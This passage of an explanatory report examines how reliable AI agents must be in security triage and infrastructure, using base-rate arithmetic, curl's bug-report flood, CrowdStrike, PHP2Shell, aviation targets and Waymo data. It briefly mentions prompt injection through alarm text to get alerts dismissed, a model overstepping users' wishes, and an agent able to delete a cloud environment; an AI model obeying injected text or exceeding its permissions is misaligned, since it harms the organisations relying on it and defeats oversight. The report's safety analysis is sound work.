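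### Ten attacks in a million events

Companies also use agents defensively, to sort the alarms that security software raises. Real attacks are so rare compared with ordinary events that even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms.

Suppose a company's computers record a million events a day, and ten of them are attacks. A detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events.

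| | Events | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks | 10 | 9.9 |
| Harmless events | 999,990 | About 10,000 |

Only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. If an agent locked the account behind each alarm, it would lock out roughly 1,000 innocent users for every attacker. Half the alarms would be real only if the detector flagged no more than one harmless event in 100,000. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of the detector because only one event in 100,000 is an attack, so a program that never raised an alarm would be right 99.999% of the time.

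If an analyst needs ten minutes per alarm, checking them all would take about 209 people working eight-hour shifts. Suppose an agent reads the alarms first, dismisses 99% of the false ones and keeps 95% of the real ones. Two or three people can check the roughly 109 alarms that remain, but the company now misses about four attacks a week instead of one every ten days. Alarms can also contain text written by the attacker, who might use prompt injection to get an alarm dismissed.

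There is little evidence on how well agents handle security alarms on their own. In January 2024, Microsoft reported that experienced analysts who used its AI assistant were 22% faster and 7% more accurate on a set of test tasks. Microsoft sells the assistant, and the study measured analysts using it rather than an agent that closes alarms alone. The share of real attacks that an agent dismisses would be a more useful figure, but a company can measure it only by staging attacks and counting how many reach an analyst.

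### Why curl stopped paying for bug reports

The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program that many other programs rely on, had a similar problem with false alarms written by AI. The project used to run a bug bounty, which paid outsiders who reported security flaws. With a language model, someone could produce a convincing report of a nonexistent flaw in minutes, while a maintainer might need hours to disprove it. The sender lost nothing if the report was false.

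According to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions*, the curl project received seven reports within 16 hours in January 2026, and 20 in the first weeks of the year. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, ended the bounty on 1 February to remove the incentive to submit worthless reports.

The reports then changed faster than most people expected. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg describes getting more reports than before, and much better ones. Reports of invented flaws have since almost disappeared. Ending the bounty probably discouraged some careless senders, but the rise in good reports is more likely due to better models, since nobody was paying for reports any more.

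Better reports can mean more work for a project's maintainers. In an invented example, a project gets 20 reports a month, each takes three hours to check, and one is valid. The maintainers spend 60 hours checking reports and fix one flaw. If they get 60 reports and 15 are valid, they spend 180 hours checking and must then fix 15 flaws. Users are safer only if the maintainers can keep up.

Models also still struggle to tell a security flaw from an ordinary bug. An Anthropic model that scanned curl in the spring reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg, quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, found the word amusing because the AI itself had confirmed them.

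### CrowdStrike's faulty update

Security tools need deep access to the machines they protect, so their mistakes can do far more damage than a false bug report, which wastes a few hours of a maintainer's time.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its conventional software, which runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, so that it can watch every other program. The update made the software try to read a 21st value from a list of 20, which crashed Windows. A fault in CrowdStrike's automatic checker had let the update through.

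CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had crashed by then. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments. Many machines crashed every time they restarted, so they couldn't download the fix and technicians had to repair them by hand. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest US companies suffered $5.4 billion in direct losses.

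A mistake in a CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million machines and left them unable to start. In an ordinary program, the same mistake would have closed only that program. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of those machines first, it would have crashed about 85,000 of them. The company has since introduced staged releases. A security agent with the same access would need the same limits, and an attacker could use prompt injection to misuse that access.

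### PHP2Shell

Attackers may act before a staged release is complete. PHP is a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. In October 2026, its developers fixed two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that let a stranger run code on a web server without logging in. Calif's *php2shell* credits the discovery to the security firms Calif and Wiz and to OpenAI. The finders used AI models to search PHP's code.

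The developers published the fixes on 21 October, four days after Amazon recorded an attempted attack, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several other security companies also saw attempts before the release. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes mass patching around the world.

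Many site owners spent that day working out whether they used PHP and whether the fix had been installed. The version number was little help. *PHP2Shell* (sonic0002, 2026) points out that a fully patched server running Ubuntu 24.04, a common operating system, still shows PHP version 8.3.6, although the official fix for that series is numbered 8.3.36. An agent told to update every server until it showed the official number might needlessly replace software that was already patched.

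| | What the software could do | What went wrong | Who noticed | Cost | Undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| curl reports, 2025–26 | Write bug reports for people to send | Many described flaws that didn't exist | The maintainers, after checking | Maintainers' time and the end of the bounty | The false reports have mostly stopped |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 (conventional software) | Run in the core of Windows | An update crashed 8.5 million machines | Customers, at once | Billions of dollars | Yes, but often by hand over several days |
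| PHP2Shell, 2026 (conventional software) | Run websites | Strangers could run code on servers | Researchers using AI | Emergency work for site owners | The fix closes the flaws but can't reverse a break-in |

### A hasty fix or a late one

A hypothetical example shows when it makes sense to patch every site without a trial. A company hosts 100,000 websites. A new patch has a 1% chance of breaking all of them, which would cost $2,000 per site, while a break-in costs $20,000 per site. The company can patch every site at once or try the patch on 1,000 sites first. If the patch is bad, the trial always reveals it.

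| | Expected cost if 2% of unpatched sites suffer a break-in each day | If 0.01% do |
|---|---|---|
| Patch everything at once | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
| One-hour trial | $1.7 million | $0.03 million |
| One-day trial | $39.6 million | $0.2 million |

A short trial is worthwhile in both columns, but a day's delay does serious harm when attacks are common. When they are rare, a longer trial does little harm and may be the better choice if some faults take hours to appear.

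CrowdStrike's update was routine, so a staged release would have reduced its customers' protection very little. PHP2Shell was more urgent because attackers were already trying to use the flaws. The danger turned out to be smaller than many feared. SC Media UK reported in late October that attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but that there was no sign of mass exploitation. Fast patching may be part of the reason, and nobody could have known the outcome on 21 October. Not every flaw justified the same haste. *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a further PHP flaw that did not get an emergency patch.

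Site owners could also gain time by temporarily limiting access to their sites, as the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation did. This annoyed visitors but was easy to reverse. A bad patch is usually reversible too, because the owner can reinstall the old version, but the theft of customer records can't be undone. That favours letting an agent patch an ordinary website without waiting for a person, provided that it starts with a few servers and a separate program restores the old version if they fail. The case is much weaker for software like CrowdStrike's, because a bad patch can stop the machine from starting, and the agent then can't repair it.

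## Engineering design and infrastructure: how rare must a failure be, and can that be shown?

A bridge collapse can't be reversed the way a bad software patch can, so engineers who build things like bridges decide in advance how rare each kind of failure must be. Some of their targets are so strict that no practical test could show whether an AI agent meets them.

### Targets that engineers already use

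The more harm a failure would do, the rarer it has to be. *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on the systems of large aircraft, gives these limits.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
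| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains where the last figure comes from. Regulators wanted faulty aircraft systems to cause fewer than one accident per 10 million flight hours. They assumed a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, so they allowed each failure a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that a failure this rare would have about a 10% chance of happening in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They consider the target reasonable because an aircraft has many systems that could fail this way.

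Factories and power stations often use IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with two limits on how often equipment may fail. One limit is per demand, meaning each time the equipment is needed, and applies to equipment that rarely has to act, such as a valve that shuts when pressure gets too high. The other is per hour, for equipment that works often or all the time. Pepperl+Fuchs, which makes industrial sensors, puts the dividing line at one demand a year.

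| Level | Failures per demand, below | Dangerous failures per hour, below |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |

If pressure in a tank gets too high once in ten years and the relief valve fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed, the tank will be in danger about once in 10,000 years. A valve that works 99.9% of the time is good enough here because the pressure seldom gets too high. An agent that ran the plant's pumps all day would have to meet a limit on dangerous errors per hour, and a 0.1% chance of one in each hour would mean nearly nine a year.

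### The rule of three

The calculation for 600 harmless prescription renewals works for any number of independent trials, n. The highest failure rate, p, that a clean record leaves plausible is the solution of:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in N trials, its owner needs about 3N trials without a failure, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials, and below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000. If one trial fails, the multiplier rises from 3 to about 4.7, so the test has to be more than 50% longer.

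An engineering firm that thoroughly checks 20 of an agent's designs every working day checks about 5,000 a year. At that rate, 3,000 designs would take about seven months, and 300,000 would take 60 years. The developer would have replaced the model long before then, and the count would have to start again even if the new model were better on average. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program, and that the only way to become confident in a fix seems to be to run the program for a long time. OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 overstepped users' wishes more often than GPT-5.5 is a good reason to take that warning seriously.

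Aviation's target is far beyond what this method can show. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, one test computer would run for 1.1 million years before the first failure, and 10,000 computers running at once would take 114 years.

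Repairing faults as testers find them doesn't help enough. One program in Butler and Finelli's data failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on fewer than one in 1,000 after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last fault would take about 340,000 years. Testers find common faults first, so the ones that remain are rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

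### Faster tests and other kinds of evidence

Butler and Finelli's argument has an exception for software that makes decisions infrequently, which may matter for AI agents. Flight software makes ten or more decisions a second, but software that makes one a day has far fewer chances to fail. Butler and Finelli calculate that if testers could check each daily decision in a tenth of a second, testing to the same target would take only about 1.3 years. An agent that plans a reservoir's releases once a day fits this exception, and its owner can test thousands of copies at once.

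Such a test is reliable only if each kind of case appears as often as it would in real use and someone knows the right answer to every case. A simulator can generate a million days at a reservoir, but none of them will include a flood during a power cut if its programmer never thought of one.

Engineers therefore rely on evidence besides testing, above all on independent backups. If two parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, both would fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Each part needs only 300,000 hours of testing without a failure, which 100 copies could complete in about four months.

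The FAA doesn't accept a design in which a single failure could be catastrophic, apart from a few extremely unlikely cases, and it counts any set of failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Under that rule, failures in two copies of the same AI model would almost certainly count as one. Models from different companies would also have trouble qualifying as independent, given how often they make the same mistakes. Conventional software has a milder form of the problem. Littlewood and Strigini report that programs written separately by different teams are more reliable together than alone, but much less reliable than they would be if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for every team to handle.

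A developer's good record is also weaker evidence than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini estimate that if a developer's last n products all met the target, and nothing else is known, the next one has an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of meeting it, which is 90% after eight successes. By the same approach, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, and only about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million.

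The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible and relies partly on how engineers develop them. Engineers list what the system must do, check that the list is complete, and verify that the design meets it. They can do this for an autopilot, but nobody can trace the billions of learned numbers in a language model back to a list of requirements.

This uncertainty hasn't made flying dangerous, and Strigini (2025) describes scheduled air travel as remarkably safe. But people learned that from decades of flights, whereas a dam's owner wants to know how reliable an agent is before letting it control the gates.

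### Self-driving cars

Driverless cars are the only physical AI system used enough for its rate of serious accidents to be measured. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate was no higher than that of US drivers, which was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

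That distance assumes a perfect record. To be reasonably sure of detecting a 20% improvement over human drivers, the fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show the cars were safe by test driving alone before selling them. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate for such injuries.

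Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has nearly reached the first distance. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers in the same areas |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

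The last row amounts to about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The figures are less informative about deaths, which Waymo combines with serious injuries. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would be involved in about three deaths over 271 million miles. By chance, they would be involved in none about 5% of the time, so even a record of no deaths over that distance would barely count as evidence.

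An independent study supports Waymo's main result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports on about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. After the researchers removed duplicates and minor scrapes that a person wouldn't report to the police, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers.

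This is good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do in the cities where they operate. It doesn't extend to snow, which those cities rarely have, or to other companies' cars. Waymo is the only company that publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates for its rivals. Waymo's total also covers many versions of its software, and the company judges separately whether each new version is ready for the road.

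Grids and reactors lack the kind of safety record that cars have. Human drivers crash often enough that their crash rate is a clear standard, and a robotaxi company can put thousands of similar cars on similar streets. A country might have a few dozen reactors of differing designs, and serious accidents are so rare that there is hardly a human accident rate to compare an AI agent against.

### Agents in engineering design

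In structural, mechanical and electrical design, an agent usually produces a calculation, drawing or piece of code that an engineer reviews. Engineers use AI to search building codes, write simulation scripts and draft programs for industrial controllers.

Published tests of agents on engineering work are too small to reveal rare errors. *FEABench* (Mudur et al., 2025) tested whether language models could operate COMSOL, a program that simulates heat, stress and fluid flow. The best method produced executable commands 88% of the time. That was a respectable result for models that are now old, but a simulation can run without errors and still describe the wrong object. The hand-checked part of the test has only 15 problems, so even an agent that solved them all could have a true failure rate of up to 18%. Reliability targets in these fields start at 99%, the highest level for which agents'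 time horizons have been estimated, and those estimates are already uncertain.

A wrong assumption can pass through a design without causing any visible inconsistency. Suppose an agent designs a beam that spans 6 metres and holds up a strip of floor 3 metres wide. For an evenly loaded beam, the greatest bending moment, which determines how strong the beam must be, is:

bending moment = load per metre × span² / 8

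Building codes typically allow for a load of about 2 kilonewtons per square metre in a home and about 7 in a library's book storage area. If the agent mistakes the library for a living room, it will design the beam for a load of 6 kilonewtons per metre and a bending moment of 27 kilonewton-metres, when the correct figures are 21 and about 95. These figures exclude the weight of the floor itself. Every later step can be correct, and the drawing will look normal, but the beam will be less than a third as strong as it should be.

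Medium-sized errors are the most dangerous. Safety margins absorb an error of 10%, and an engineer will probably notice a beam that is 1,000 times too weak because someone confused millimetres with metres. An error by a factor of two to five exceeds most margins but is small enough to look plausible. Confusing pounds of force with newtons produces an error in this range, a factor of about 4.4. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one program supplied figures based on pounds and another read them as newtons.

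The Norwegian oil platform Sleipner A sank in 1991 after an error in the same range. A computer model had underestimated the shear stress in parts of its concrete base by 47%, so the real stress was nearly twice the calculated one. As a result, the engineers made some walls too thin, and one failed while the crew was lowering the base into the water for a test. Nobody died, but the loss came to about $700 million. No AI was involved, but an agent setting up the same model could make the same mistake, and a reviewer who checked only the arithmetic would miss it.

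How bad such an error is depends on whether anyone can test the product before people rely on it. An electronics company can build and measure a test circuit board, and a carmaker can crash a prototype. A bridge is usually the only one of its kind, so its first full test often comes when people start using it. The engineer who seals the drawings would do best to estimate the main loads before seeing the agent's figures.

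### Advice and control

For grids, waterworks and nuclear plants, the main distinction is between an agent that advises operators and one that sends commands to equipment. Staff at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, for instance, use an AI tool to search technical documents. The tool could return an outdated procedure, but a person would have to act on that procedure before it could affect the plant.

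In December 2025, US and Australian cybersecurity agencies and their partners in five other countries published non-binding guidance on AI in operational technology, meaning the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and switches. They advise owners to use AI only where it has a clear advantage over simpler tools, to test it before connecting it, and to keep people able to override it and run the plant without it. They prefer designs that send data out of the plant to the AI system over ones that give the AI permanent access to the plant. They warn that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these settings.

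Existing rules favour AI that advises operators over AI that controls equipment. North American grid standards require certified operators in the control rooms that run the transmission system, and US nuclear rules have long allowed only licensed operators to work a reactor's controls. In 2024, the US, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint principles under which an AI system should get closer scrutiny the more autonomy it has and the worse its failure would be.

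The FAA has a useful standard for judging whether people have enough time and information to catch an error. If a design depends on the crew to correct a failure, the manufacturer has to verify that a warning will appear, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act in time. The agency doesn't consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew error, so a manufacturer can't lower its risk estimate by assuming a probability that the crew will catch the failure. A grid company could apply the same test to how its operators review an agent's advice. The review process would fail if an operator had 30 seconds to accept a switching plan and no separate calculation of which lines it would overload.

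A few narrower AI systems do control equipment. Since 2018, Google has let one adjust the cooling in some of its data centres. In 2022, the Japanese company Yokogawa let another run part of a chemical plant for 35 days. Neither was a language model, and both worked within limits that engineers had set.

### Simple limits on a complex agent

In February 2021, someone changed the sodium hydroxide setting at a water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, from 100 parts per million to 11,100. Sodium hydroxide is caustic in large amounts. An operator saw the change and reversed it at once. Officials first blamed a hacker, though a former city manager later suggested that an employee had probably made a mistake. In either case, a small program that rejected any setting above, say, 200 parts per million would have blocked the command.

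When nobody can fully verify an AI agent, the usual compromise is to let it propose commands and have a simple program check each one against fixed limits. If a command falls outside them, the program blocks it or hands control to a basic, well-tested controller. In Google's data centre cooling system, for example, the AI picks new settings every five minutes, and the data centre's own control system checks them before using them.

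Suppose an agent issues a dangerous command once in 10,000 hours, and the limiter misses one dangerous command in 10,000. If the two fail independently, a dangerous command gets through once in 100 million hours. Testing that rate directly would take 300 million hours without a failure. Testing the parts separately would take 30,000 hours without a dangerous command from the agent, which ten copies could complete in about four months, and 30,000 trials without a miss by the limiter. If the agent's model changes, only the agent needs retesting.

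Engineers can sometimes go further and prove mathematically that a small program never passes a value above its limit. Littlewood and Strigini caution that a proof applies only to a description of the system. It wouldn't rule out a limit that was set too high or a broken sensor that was reporting the wrong dose.

A limiter can't make up for something the agent fails to do, just as the safeguards couldn't help with missed sepsis patients. If contaminated water arrives and the agent leaves the chlorine unchanged, the plant needs a separate alarm. Commands that are each permitted can also do harm together. Two valves may each be safe to close alone, but closing both quickly can send a pressure wave through the pipes and burst them.

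The limiter must also have a safe state to fall back on. A factory can often just stop, but an aircraft in flight can't, and cutting the power to a hospital is dangerous. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit the pedestrian and stopped. Its software misread the collision as a side impact and began pulling the car over to make it safe, which dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet.

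### Why there are so few accidents to study

There appears to be no public record of a serious accident at a power grid, waterworks or nuclear plant that investigators have traced to an AI agent. The closest cases involve older software, a person's command and a driverless car.

| | What the software could do | What went wrong | Who noticed | Cost | Undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipner A, 1991 (conventional software) | Calculate stresses for engineers | Underestimated them by 47% | The crew, when a wall failed | About $700 million | No, the owners built a new base |
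| Oldsmar, 2021 (conventional software) | Set chemical doses | Accepted a setting 111 times too high | An operator, at once | None | Yes, before the water changed |
| Cruise, 2023 | Drive without a person | Dragged a pedestrian while pulling over | People at the scene | Serious injuries and a suspended permit | No |

The most likely reason is that few agents control anything dangerous. Amazon's Kiro could delete a cloud environment because an engineer's permissions allowed it, but plants usually keep their control networks separate from office software. An agent's role in an accident may also go unrecognised. If an operator follows an agent's bad advice, the plant's records will show the operator's command, and investigators may call it human error.

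Even an accident-free record would prove little at this stage. If 20 waterworks had each let an agent run their pumps for a year without an accident, that would total about 175,000 hours. By the rule of three, this would rule out only accident rates above one in 58,000 hours, so each waterworks could still have an accident about every seven years on average.
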